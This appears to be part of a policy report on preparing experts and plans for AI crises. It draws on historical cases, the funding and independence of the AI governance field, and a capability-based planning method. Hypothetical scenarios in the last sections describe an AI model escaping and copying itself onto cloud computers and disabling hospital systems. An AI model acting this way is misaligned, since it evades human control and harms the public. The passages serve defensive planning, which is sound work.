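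Those negotiations began in 1994, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The negotiators adopted a worldwide monitoring system that includes 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, with a data centre in Vienna. The system drew directly on the experts' trials, the last of which was still running during the negotiations. The experts also had unusually direct access to the decision-makers, because they reported to the Geneva conference that negotiated the treaty.

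The end of the Cold War explains why governments wanted a test ban in the 1990s much better than the group's work does. Their work also could not make governments ratify one. The treaty cannot enter into force without the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. But the monitoring system went into operation, and it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. Without the earlier work, the negotiators might have commissioned something similar, but they would have had two years to do what had taken the group almost twenty, and they could not have pointed to trials in which Soviet and American scientists had already exchanged data.

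No emergency forced a decision in this case, so it is evidence about using a policy window rather than deciding under pressure. Its lessons suit long-term work that depends on slowly changing facts and requires rivals to trust the same measurements.

### Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991

In August 1991 hard-liners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union began to break up, with nuclear weapons stationed in several of its republics. In November, only three months after the coup, four researchers at Harvard, Kurt Campbell, Ashton Carter, Steven Miller and Charles Zraket, published *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of what might happen to the weapons and how the United States could help to secure them. Carter and Zraket had been working on the subject for years, and in 1987 had co-edited *Managing Nuclear Operations*, a long book on how governments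 command and control nuclear forces.

Congress did not want to send money to Moscow. Earlier that November, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had withdrawn a proposal to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid. On 19 November Carter briefed Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar on the Harvard study, and two days later he briefed a larger group of senators. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 12 December, and the Soviet Union dissolved two weeks later.

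In 1993 Carter joined the Pentagon, where he oversaw the programme, known as Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia. American money helped, but so did years of diplomacy, security assurances and, in Ukraine's case, compensation for the uranium in the warheads.

Two influential senators probably already wanted to act, and the study gave them an argument that worked on their colleagues. The timing suggests that the briefings changed votes, since a proposal that looked hopeless in the middle of the month passed overwhelmingly by the end of it. But Nunn had visited Moscow after the coup and needed no persuading. The new bill also asked for less than half as much money and was presented as defence against stray warheads rather than as foreign aid. Much of the story of the briefings comes from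 Carter and his colleagues, and people tend to remember their own presentations as important.

### The bank rescue of 2008

Chatham House compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, and attributed their different results to four factors. Framing determines whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat. Authority must be concentrated enough for someone to decide quickly, and others must accept that person's right to do so. People need existing pathways for carrying out those decisions. Reforms last only if the important parties have incentives to keep them once the danger has passed.

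On this account, the financial crisis had all four. Every major economy faced failing banks and frozen credit at the same time, so all of them gained from working together. Central banks and finance ministries already had wide powers to act. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum and turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. They later agreed on tougher bank capital rules, known as Basel III.

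Chatham House adds that experts diagnosed the crisis quickly because they understood well how financial trouble spreads. That seems generous, given that in March 2007 Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. The reforms were undoubtedly large, but Chatham House acknowledges that people still dispute whether the response succeeded.

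The US Treasury also had a written plan. In April 2008, a month after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel completed a memo titled *"Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan*. Its main proposal was for the government to buy $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks. It also covered alternatives, including insuring the assets and buying shares in the banks. The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, discussed the plan with Bernanke but did not take it to Congress, which was unlikely to approve such a plan before matters got worse.

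Lehman Brothers failed in September, and Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets, which was the memo's main proposal on a larger scale. The House rejected the bill on 29 September, but a revised version became law on 3 October. Eleven days later the Treasury announced that it would use $250 billion to buy shares in banks, an approach the memo had listed as an alternative, and in November Paulson dropped the plan to buy the assets.

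The Treasury could change course so quickly because Congress had defined "troubled assets" very broadly. Besides mortgages, the term covered any financial instrument that the Treasury secretary, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought it necessary to buy for financial stability. If the law had allowed only the purchase of mortgage assets, Paulson would have had to return to a Congress that had already rejected him once. Those who draft emergency measures might therefore specify who decides and what they must report, but leave the choice of instrument fairly open. The drawback is that legislators may find they have approved something quite different from what they debated.

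The memo's influence is hard to measure. Its authors had access to the decision-makers because they worked in the same building, and Kashkari went on to run the rescue programme. But Britain announced on 8 October that it would buy shares in its banks, and many economists were recommending the same thing. The Treasury might have changed course even if the memo had not listed this option in April. The memo probably saved time in September, when officials had to write a request to Congress within days.

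### WannaCry and COVID-19

WannaCry was a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to release them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time.

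Microsoft had released a repair for the software flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain had opened a National Cyber Security Centre the previous October. Chatham House credits the centre's technical reputation with enabling it, despite being new, to coordinate the response alongside the private companies that led the first efforts. But the attack stopped spreading that evening because an independent researcher, who was not following anyone's plan, had bought a domain name that the malicious program checked before running. Prepared expertise mattered here mostly in the sense that a skilled person happened to be examining the program.

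The aftermath is more useful. Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but very little new international governance followed, which Chatham House attributes to no international institution having jurisdiction or a procedure ready. The attack and the technology were the same in both cases, so this is better evidence that existing pathways matter than a comparison between a bank crisis and a disease. It is not conclusive, because Britain's hospitals had suffered badly and its government had stronger reasons to act than most others.

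Of the three crises, COVID-19 is the failure. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not compel governments to act. Governments adopted very different policies, competed for vaccines and blamed one another. Chatham House concludes that crises with a disputed origin, politicised experts and an obvious target for blame are the least likely to lead to good governance. An AI accident at an American or Chinese company could easily have all three features.

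The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's main plan, a government strategy published in 2011, dealt with influenza. The planners assumed that nobody could stop a new strain from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick with stockpiled antiviral drugs until a vaccine arrived. Those drugs do not work against a coronavirus, and the planners had given little thought to mass testing or to closing much of the economy. Outsiders had also missed the problem, and the 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness.

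Nine years of lead time therefore did not protect against choosing the wrong scenario. This is an example of Ord's nearsightedness, but British planners could have corrected for it. Outbreaks of two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already shown that influenza was not the only pandemic threat. A plan organised around what a disease does, such as whether people can pass it on before they feel ill, would have been useful against more of these threats.

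Some earlier research did help against COVID-19. After SARS and MERS, scientists identified the viral protein that a vaccine should target and found a way to hold it in the right shape. Several vaccine makers used that work within weeks of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Chatham House credits the vaccines with finally bringing down the global death rate. That research had little to do with coordination, and the governments that benefited from it did not cooperate better as a result.

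### How much can these cases prove?

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened in them, whereas nobody writes histories of contingency plans that were never used. Testing whether plans help also requires looking at crises that ended badly. If experts had a plan ready in eight of ten crises that ended well and in eight of ten that ended badly, the comparison would give no evidence that plans help. Governments plan for many emergencies, so plans could well have been common in the crises that ended badly, but nobody seems to have counted.

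Expertise may also accompany success without causing it. A government that takes a threat seriously will probably both pay for research on it and act when a crisis comes, so an observer could easily mistake the research for the cause of the action. Nunn, for example, was already interested in Soviet weapons and might have found another argument if Harvard had not supplied one.

Chatham House avoids part of the selection problem by including a failure and choosing cases with different kinds of response. But it derived its four factors from the same three crises it uses to illustrate them. The financial crisis had all four and COVID-19 lacked most of them, so comparing the two cannot show which factors mattered. Framing fits the comparison especially poorly, because British ministers presented COVID-19 as a security threat, which Chatham House says gave them resources they could not otherwise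 have used, yet the pandemic is its example of what to avoid. The factors are a sensible checklist for planners, and Chatham House bases its AI recommendations on them, but they are hypotheses that still need to be tested on other crises.

With so few cases, the best approach is probably the one Zaidi and Dafoe took to 1946. They treated the whole episode as a single observation whose outcome one large shock might have changed, so they looked for evidence in the many smaller decisions along the way rather than in the final result. For the other cases, this means asking whether leaders adopted something close to the prepared work, whether they changed course soon after receiving it, and whether they could easily have got something similar elsewhere.

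| Prepared work | Time before the decision | Who took it to the decision-makers | What they used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for atomic energy, 1946 | About 3 months, after 18 months of earlier proposals | Baruch, who had not written it | The general scheme, with major changes |
| Arms control theory, 1960 | About 12 years | Experts who had become advisers | The case for limiting missile defences |
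| Seismic monitoring, 1976 | About 20 years | The experts, who reported to the negotiating conference | The design of the monitoring system |
| Harvard study, 1991 | Days, after years of related work | Carter and two senators | The argument for securing the weapons |
| Treasury memo, 2008 | 5 months | Its authors, inside the Treasury | The main proposal, then an alternative |
| British influenza strategy, 2011 | 9 years | Officials who already owned it | Little after the first weeks |

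Work prepared long in advance was not more likely to succeed. The Harvard study was only days old when senators used it, while the British influenza strategy had been government policy for nine years when it proved inadequate. In the two clearest successes, the seismic trials and the Harvard study, people who understood the work explained it to decision-makers. Baruch is the counterexample, though his negotiations would probably have failed anyway. In the British case, access did not help because the plan was for the wrong problem. Six cases chosen because they were interesting cannot establish a pattern, but they are consistent with Dafoe's emphasis on trained people with trusted access.

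The seismic monitoring system is the best evidence for a causal claim, because what the negotiators adopted closely matched what the experts had tested, and nobody else had produced anything comparable. It supports only the narrow claim that years of joint technical work can make an agreement easier to check once governments want it. The Harvard study is the best case for decisions made under pressure. Its effect was smaller than the legend suggests, but the sequence of events is short, and the change in Congress came just after the briefings. The Treasury memo is somewhat weaker evidence because its fallback was an obvious idea that others were already promoting. The ABM Treaty supports a claim about the influence of ideas, which historians still contest.

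Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI. Governments controlled the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies lead in AI. Nuclear tests are easier to detect from outside, and Hiroshima had shown everyone what the weapons could do before negotiations began. The first difference matters most for prepared expertise. Carter knew which senators to brief because the decision belonged to Congress, but a company's executives may have no obligation to listen to anyone.

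Better evidence would have to come from plans that someone listed before knowing how they turned out. A finance ministry or a health department could publish the titles and dates of its old contingency plans. Historians could then check how many were written for an emergency that later happened, how many were opened by officials, and how many were followed. Researchers on AI coordination could prepare for the same check by recording now what each of their proposals is for and who is supposed to use it.

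## Building a body of experts and keeping it independent

If trained people with trusted access are more useful in a crisis than old documents, someone has to train them, pay them and introduce them to the people in charge. This takes years, and whoever provides the money or the introductions gains some influence over what the experts say.

### How people become useful advisers

Many people enter AI governance research through a fellowship of a few months, during which they write a paper under a more experienced researcher, partly as a test. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe listed screening, credentialing and placing junior researchers as benefits of funding research. He also mentioned "absorptive capacity", here meaning enough senior people to supervise newcomers. A donor can fund a hundred more fellowships next year, but training the supervisors takes longer.

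Jade Leung's career shows how long the whole process can take. She worked in Dafoe's group at Oxford in its early years and then led the governance team at OpenAI. By May 2026 she was chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and also advised the prime minister on AI. She rose quickly, partly because hardly anyone in the field was senior when she joined.

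Placements put experts inside government for a limited time. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, pays people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, usually for a year or two. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities or one another, although the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, regards this as a stopgap. People on placements learn things that are hard to pick up from outside, such as which aide reads the memos and how late a bill can still change.

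Public bodies also need permanent technical staff, because without them officials can easily write rules that nobody knows how to enforce. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China with the methods available at the time. European law required developers of the most powerful models to run state-of-the-art safety evaluations, but for many risks no evaluation existed. Technical staff could have pointed this out before the law passed.

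The costs in the table come from IFP and from Wallsten's (2026) *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, the Technology Policy Institute's proposal for a new research institute. The times for the research programme are also Wallsten's, and the other times are rough judgements.

| Way of building capacity | Cost | Time before it helps | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
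| Fellowship or research visit | $50,000 to $75,000 for three to six months | Years for a newcomer, months for an established expert | People leave the field or lose touch with the technology |
| Long research programme | About $12 million a year for 14 scholars | Five years to reach full size, a decade or more for basic ideas | Donors withdraw, or a host university closes it |
| Placement in government | One salary, sometimes paid by a non-profit | Several months | The posting ends, or the official loses office |
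| Technical staff in a public body | About $350,000 per person a year | Months, mostly spent on hiring | Companies offer more, or a new government changes the mission |
| Relationships with officials and developers | About $800,000 a year for workshops | Years | Either person changes jobs |

Some of these losses, such as a lapsed security clearance, are easy to overlook. A former American official can usually regain a clearance without a new investigation only within two years of leaving, so an expert who was cleared to read secret intelligence in 2024 may have to wait for a new investigation in 2027.

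### How many people and how much money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a blog post from September, gives the best public headcount. It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The table behind the non-technical figure lists 489 people at 45 organisations. Of these, 85 worked for the British, American and EU government bodies, 20 for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 79 for groups that the post classed as advocacy. The other 300 or so were mostly in universities and think tanks, and only some of them studied coordination.

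The author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what they called an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that successive versions of the technical count added people who had been there for years, and suggested the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher. Better counting also explains some of the apparent growth in non-technical staff from 100 in 2022. The figures are good enough to show that the field is small, but not to measure its growth from year to year.

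Total spending is harder to find. If each of the 300 people outside government, developers and advocacy costs $200,000 to $450,000 a year, the total is roughly $60 million to $135 million a year. The upper rate is Wallsten's budget divided by his 26 permanent staff, and it is probably high because that budget also covers visitors and conferences. Wallsten estimates the annual budget of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one of the larger policy groups, at $8 million to $10 million, based on its total funding since 2019.

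Official figures exist for government institutes, but they need some care. The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP counts $15 million because it adds $5 million, half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. All of NIST's AI research, including the centre's share, received $55 million, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

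The administration has requested $27 million for the centre for 2027. IFP thinks it needs $84 million. IFP listed the tasks the administration had assigned to the centre, estimated the staff for each after talking to people at organisations that test AI models, and priced every post at about $350,000, including overheads. It then added support staff, contractors and computing. The total depends mostly on the staffing estimates. A reduced version of the centre came to $26 million. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to make the centre permanent, has suggested about $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount because he could not say exactly what the centre would need.

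Britain spends far more. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government backing. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff, so the newspaper's headcount may be too low. The £360 million probably covers several years, because Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would put that budget at around $80 million.

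### A RAND for artificial intelligence

Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute, believes the field's biggest problem is a shortage of ideas. He points out that even "AI safety" has at least four meanings, so people who appear to disagree at a summit may be talking about different things. He proposes an institute with ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers, 20 to 30 visitors a year and enough money to work undisturbed for a decade.

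Wallsten's model is RAND from the late 1940s to the early 1960s. Its researchers and their associates studied deterrence, second-strike capability, how threats can influence an opponent without a war, and how a small conflict might grow into a large one. He argues that the resulting vocabulary made later controls on nuclear weapons possible, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, though he concedes that the same ideas might have emerged without RAND.

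Some of these ideas emerged outside RAND. Wallsten's examples include Bernard Brodie's work on deterrence from 1945, when he was at Yale. He joined RAND only in 1951. Herman Kahn published *On Escalation* in 1965, after he had left RAND to found another institute. Thomas Schelling spent about a year at RAND. RAND was the most important centre, but this history also supports paying for people to move between several institutions, and the visitors in Wallsten's plan may be as valuable as the permanent scholars.

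RAND's money came mostly from the military. The Army Air Forces started it in 1945 as a project at Douglas Aircraft, with about $10 million in unspent wartime research funds. The Ford Foundation helped it become a separate non-profit in 1948, but the Air Force remained its main customer throughout the years that Wallsten admires. This weakens his claim that RAND was independent of the agencies it served. It also casts doubt on his argument that the new institute could do without developers' secrets because nuclear strategists "did not need enriched uranium". Those strategists still needed military information. In the early 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter's team at RAND used Air Force data on bases, aircraft and warning times to study where to base American bombers, and found that a surprise attack could destroy many of them on the ground. The Air Force could act on this finding because it had requested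 the study.

An AI institute with no such customer would have more freedom but less information. Wallsten wants it to publish a yearly assessment of whether safety frameworks constrain developers. Researchers could compare the published promises with developers' public conduct, but they would need internal records or candid interviews to learn whether a framework changed a decision to release a model.

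Wallsten himself notes other weaknesses in the comparison. RAND's theories suited two superpowers with weapons that each could roughly count, whereas AI involves dozens of governments and thousands of companies, whose capabilities are hard to observe and easy to copy. RAND analysts also assumed that people would behave more rationally than they did, which contributed to serious misjudgements in Vietnam. And they had great influence with little democratic oversight.

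The timetable is a more practical difficulty. The institute would begin with three or four scholars and reach full strength only in its fourth or fifth year. At the hypothetical 30 percent yearly risk used earlier, the first crisis has about a two-in-three chance of coming before the fourth year. Wallsten does not claim to be preparing an emergency team, and slow work on basic concepts could still be valuable in later crises. But anyone mainly concerned with the next few years could spend the same $12 million on about 34 technical staff in government, at IFP's rate.

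He would also put the institute far from Washington, so that its scholars would have time to think and would not become lobbyists. One senior employee, at $250,000 a year, would track upcoming decisions and get the right paper to the right official in time. That is a sensible use of money, but that employee could not brief officials as a study's author, the way Carter briefed the senators in 1991.

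Wallsten takes seriously the objection that AI may be too diffuse a problem for any institute to analyse as RAND analysed nuclear war. He answers that $12 million a year is little to spend to avoid needing such ideas and not having them. The same could be said of many proposals, so it helps that he also offers a test. If the institute has not demonstrably informed any decision after five years, he thinks its founders should redesign it or shut it down.

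### Who pays, and who opens the door

Many AI governance groups depend on a few donors. By 2025 CSET had raised more than $100 million. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which also supported Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Horizon. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors, so much of the research on how to restrain AI companies has relied on money from someone with a stake in one of them.

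This does not mean that anyone has changed a finding to please him. Donors probably have more influence through whom they choose to support. A foundation that worries about catastrophic risk will naturally hire and fund people who share that worry, and after ten years those people will be the field's senior figures. They may all be sincere and still share blind spots, such as overestimating how much governments can do or neglecting risks that matter more to poorer countries.

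Wallsten wants developers and foundations to put $250 million into a trust, with no way to take the money back. At 5 percent a year, this would pay for the whole institute. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. The model is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts and has a $280 million trust that Meta cannot reclaim. Such a trust prevents donors from punishing an unwelcome report by withdrawing money. It protects less against influence at the beginning, when the founders choose the first trustees and write the mandate, and Wallsten acknowledges that this is when influence is strongest. Raising the money could also be difficult. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, his closest model for the organisation itself, hoped for a $300 million endowment, but forty years later it operates on $9 million to $11 million a year and often runs a deficit.

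Access creates a different kind of dependence, because developers decide what outsiders may see. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, under agreements with developers, who often switch off safeguards for the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model before the public could use it, The New York Times reports. But the institute has no power to demand access, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. The institute also keeps much of its research private. A tester who embarrasses a company may worry about losing access, even if the company has never threatened to withdraw it.

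Experts who have worked for a developer bring useful knowledge but may have a conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining, and the company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion. Few people will give up a potential gain that large. In the United States, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the American centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A body whose experts all come from one or two companies could suddenly become useless if those companies fell out of favour.

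### Does the field serve the largest developers?

Critics of the field argue that its work helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford lawyers, safety teams and licences that a start-up may not be able to, so strict rules could protect large developers from competition. Warnings about open models, which anyone can download, also help companies that sell access to closed ones. Critics also say that researchers who move between think tanks, government and developers unknowingly pass on the developers' view of the problem. In 2023, Politico reported similar concerns that Horizon's fellows were steering Congress to focus on distant catastrophes and to adopt rules that would favour the leading firms. Horizon denied promoting any company's agenda.

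The economic part of the argument has some support. Wallsten cites research finding that heavy regulation of AI development can raise barriers to entry, and Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration or approval rules could favour established firms. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, but a company may want a competent regulator for several reasons, including fear of an incompetent one.

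Supporters reply that limiting the strictest rules to frontier developers would spare start-ups most of the cost. They also argue that a government with few experts of its own is easier for industry to capture, because its officials have to take companies' word on technical claims they cannot judge. Wallsten describes a model by the economist Steven Callander in which regulating a new industry is a race between policymakers, who are learning how to regulate it, and companies, which are gaining the political power to shape the rules. If the model is right, waiting for the field to mature would help the companies.

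Neither side has much direct evidence about the researchers. A better test would compare the recommendations of researchers who took developers' money or later worked for them with those of equally qualified researchers who did neither. If the first group consistently opposed measures that would cost the leading companies money, the critics would have a strong case. Until someone runs this test, it seems reasonable to assume that funding and careers have some effect on recommendations, and to ask researchers to disclose both.

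### Where the experts should work

A body within government is closest to the authority to act, but the American case shows how little this can be worth. In June 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute and changed its mission. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall, who succeeded Burns after Burns's removal in April 2026, lasted three months, and that the head of NIST took over as acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By November the centre had yet another name and no permanent head, and former officials told Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics saw this as a threat to the centre's independence, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it influence and money.

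Transformer reports that the original institute's staff continued testing models and that many people regard them as some of the best technical talent in Washington. Wallsten's description of the institute as "dismantled" therefore overstates the damage to its expertise, but the staff lacked influence. When the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, the centre appears to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. More money would not have solved that problem. The British institute has no regulatory power either, but Transformer considers it more influential, partly because its leaders have close ties to the prime minister's office and the intelligence services.

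Universities and think tanks can keep staff through a change of government and can criticise both officials and companies. But research groups within them depend on their hosts' support. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, even though donors had promised it up to £13.3 million six years earlier. The faculty that housed it had stopped it from raising money in 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts. The institute blamed administrative friction, and some accounts also mention controversies involving its director. Researchers at universities and think tanks also tend to learn about a crisis late, at about the same time as journalists.

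People inside a developer may know about a problem within minutes. They understand the systems and can reach the executives who decide whether to switch a model off. Dafoe himself moved to Google DeepMind. But developers control what their employees may publish and whether they keep their jobs. There are also few of these insiders. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, based on a rough estimate of staffing, that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Insiders can speak out together, as the 1,171 employees who signed July's statement did, but an adviser who discovers something alarming may be legally barred from telling anyone outside the company.

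For a decision under pressure, it would therefore be best to have people in all three places who already know one another. Government posts seem the most urgent need in the United States, provided someone with authority will listen. Outside institutes could also reduce the damage from losing those posts by hiring experts who leave or lose their jobs when an administration changes. Ten senior positions would cost about $2.5 million a year at Wallsten's rates, and would keep those experts up to date and available to the next official who needs them.

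## Planning and rehearsing a response

Experts in the right places still have to decide which emergencies to prepare for. Governments usually list the threats they can think of, estimate how likely and harmful each one is, and prepare for those that rank highest. Britain used this method and prepared for influenza, which topped its national risk register from 2008 to 2020.

### Planning without probabilities

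That procedure needs a likelihood for every threat, and nobody has good estimates for AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. It also notes that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Britain's risk register treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden emergency. As a result, the AI disasters that are hardest to foresee tend to be left out before anyone plans a response.

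In capability-based planning, a government first works out what it would need to be able to do across many different emergencies. A fire brigade, for example, can prepare water, ladders and a way to find the address without knowing which building will burn next. American defence planners have worked this way since the early 2000s, and in 2026 British officials assessed 23 national response capabilities. Mengesha and four co-authors, who did their work in the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce programme, want governments to do the same for AI.

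Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether any law would let that agency order the cloud company to switch the machines off.

The method still requires some prediction, because someone has to choose the scenarios, and a lopsided choice produces lopsided preparations. Mengesha and colleagues cite the United States, where 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of capabilities concerned terrorism. They also concede that giving every scenario equal weight is itself a judgement. If a third of the scenarios involve engineered diseases, those diseases get a third of the weight, whether or not anyone intended it.

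### From scenarios to priorities

To make their choice of scenarios less arbitrary, the researchers picked four classes of threat and described each with three two-way distinctions, which they call axes.

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Few or many hold the capability; tangible or intangible harm; recursive self-improvement has or has not happened |
| Concentration of power | Someone does or does not intend the outcome; the actor has or lacks authority; a human approves the decisive act or the AI acts alone |
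| AI and biology | Intent; authority; few or many hold the capability |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intent; few or many hold the capability; human approval or AI acting alone |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. In the loss-of-control class, for example, a single company's experimental model that escapes and disables hospital computers would fit the combination of a capability that few people hold, tangible harm and no self-improvement. If several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team took the most severe one, so the collection overrepresents disasters. Eight scenarios in each of four classes should make 32, but the paper gives the size of the full collection as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

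The researchers then listed 65 capabilities, each a function that a government applies to a target. For example, "contain × computing power" means being able to cut off the machines running a dangerous model. A rater answers up to five questions for each pairing of a capability with a scenario.

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
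| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Externalities (X) | How much harm would using it do? | 1 (low) to 3 (severe) |

If the answer to the first question is no, raters leave the rest blank. The scales are coarse because, with so few raters, finer scores would have been mostly noise. Raters write down their reasons before choosing a score.

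Timing affects most of the answers, so the rater divides the scenario into steps. Suppose, in the escaped-model example, that the company notices the copying on day 1 but tells nobody. On day 2 it informs the government and traces the copies to a cloud company in the same country. On day 4 the copies spread to machines abroad. A shutdown order becomes usable at the first step where it is needed, a well-meaning government would know that and agree to act, and the order can reach the machines. Here that is day 2, so the rater judges effectiveness, necessity and harm as of that day. For deployability, the rater uses the last moment before delay makes things worse, which is day 3, and asks whether officials who had prepared nothing could get a valid order to the cloud company by then.

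The last step is to apply a decision rule. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful:

R(c) = number of scenarios s for which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2.

These are hypothetical ratings for the escaped model:

| Capability | A | D | N | E | X | Counts under the no-regret rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the cloud company to switch off the machines | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |
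| Act jointly with other governments once the copies spread | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Shut down every large data centre in the country | Yes | No | No | 3 | 3 | No, too harmful |
| Inspect companies that make synthetic DNA | No | | | | | No, not applicable |

The planner gives the shutdown order and the joint action one point each for this scenario, then scores all the other scenarios the same way. If the order scored in 12 of 28 scenarios and joint action in 21, joint action would rank higher, even though the order does more to address this particular escape. The no-regret rule ignores deployability, but the "no" in that column means that officials have to begin the work before the crisis starts.

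If officials' priorities change, they can apply a different rule to the same ratings. A government that cared only about decisive measures would require E = 3, which would rule out joint action here. One that wanted to avoid harming third parties would require X = 1, which would rule out the shutdown order.

The term "no-regret" is too strong for what the formula measures. A capability that helped in 20 scenarios and did severe, lasting damage in two others would still score 20. The formula also ignores the cost of building the capability, which a government may well regret.

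### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues did the rating themselves and had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. With 28 scenarios, that covers 364 of the 1,820 capability-scenario pairings. They describe their results as illustrative and treat the rankings as tentative.

Mobilising a country's own institutions and joint international action (coordination between governments) were the top two capabilities under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing a deployed model qualified in 32 percent. Coordination was useful almost everywhere but rarely solved the problem by itself.

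Nearly all the rated capabilities needed advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, compared with 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyberattacks. Health services and cybersecurity agencies already exist, which probably explains much of the difference.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that were right, partial preparation would achieve very little. If each of a government's twelve capabilities had an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all twelve would work is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. But it is hard to judge in advance whether a capability has a substitute. WannaCry's spread was slowed when a researcher registered a domain name that happened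 to disable it, and nobody planning a response would have listed that as an option.

The method favours coordination, which makes its high rank less impressive. "Mobilise institutions" is broad enough to apply to almost any emergency, and it rarely harms anyone. When judging one capability, the raters also assumed that whatever had to follow it would be in place. This favours coordination, which achieves little unless somebody can then contain the model. The paper suggests that governments could act before agreeing on their attitude to risk, because most of the rules gave similar rankings. But four of the five rules shown set the same minimum effectiveness, so their rankings were bound to agree to some extent, and the ranking changed when that minimum changed.

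A larger panel of outside experts could settle some of this. The team also tried using language models as raters, and says their ratings would first need to be checked against experts' judgement. Until then, the pilot mainly shows that five people can apply the procedure and that it produces questions a ministry could answer.

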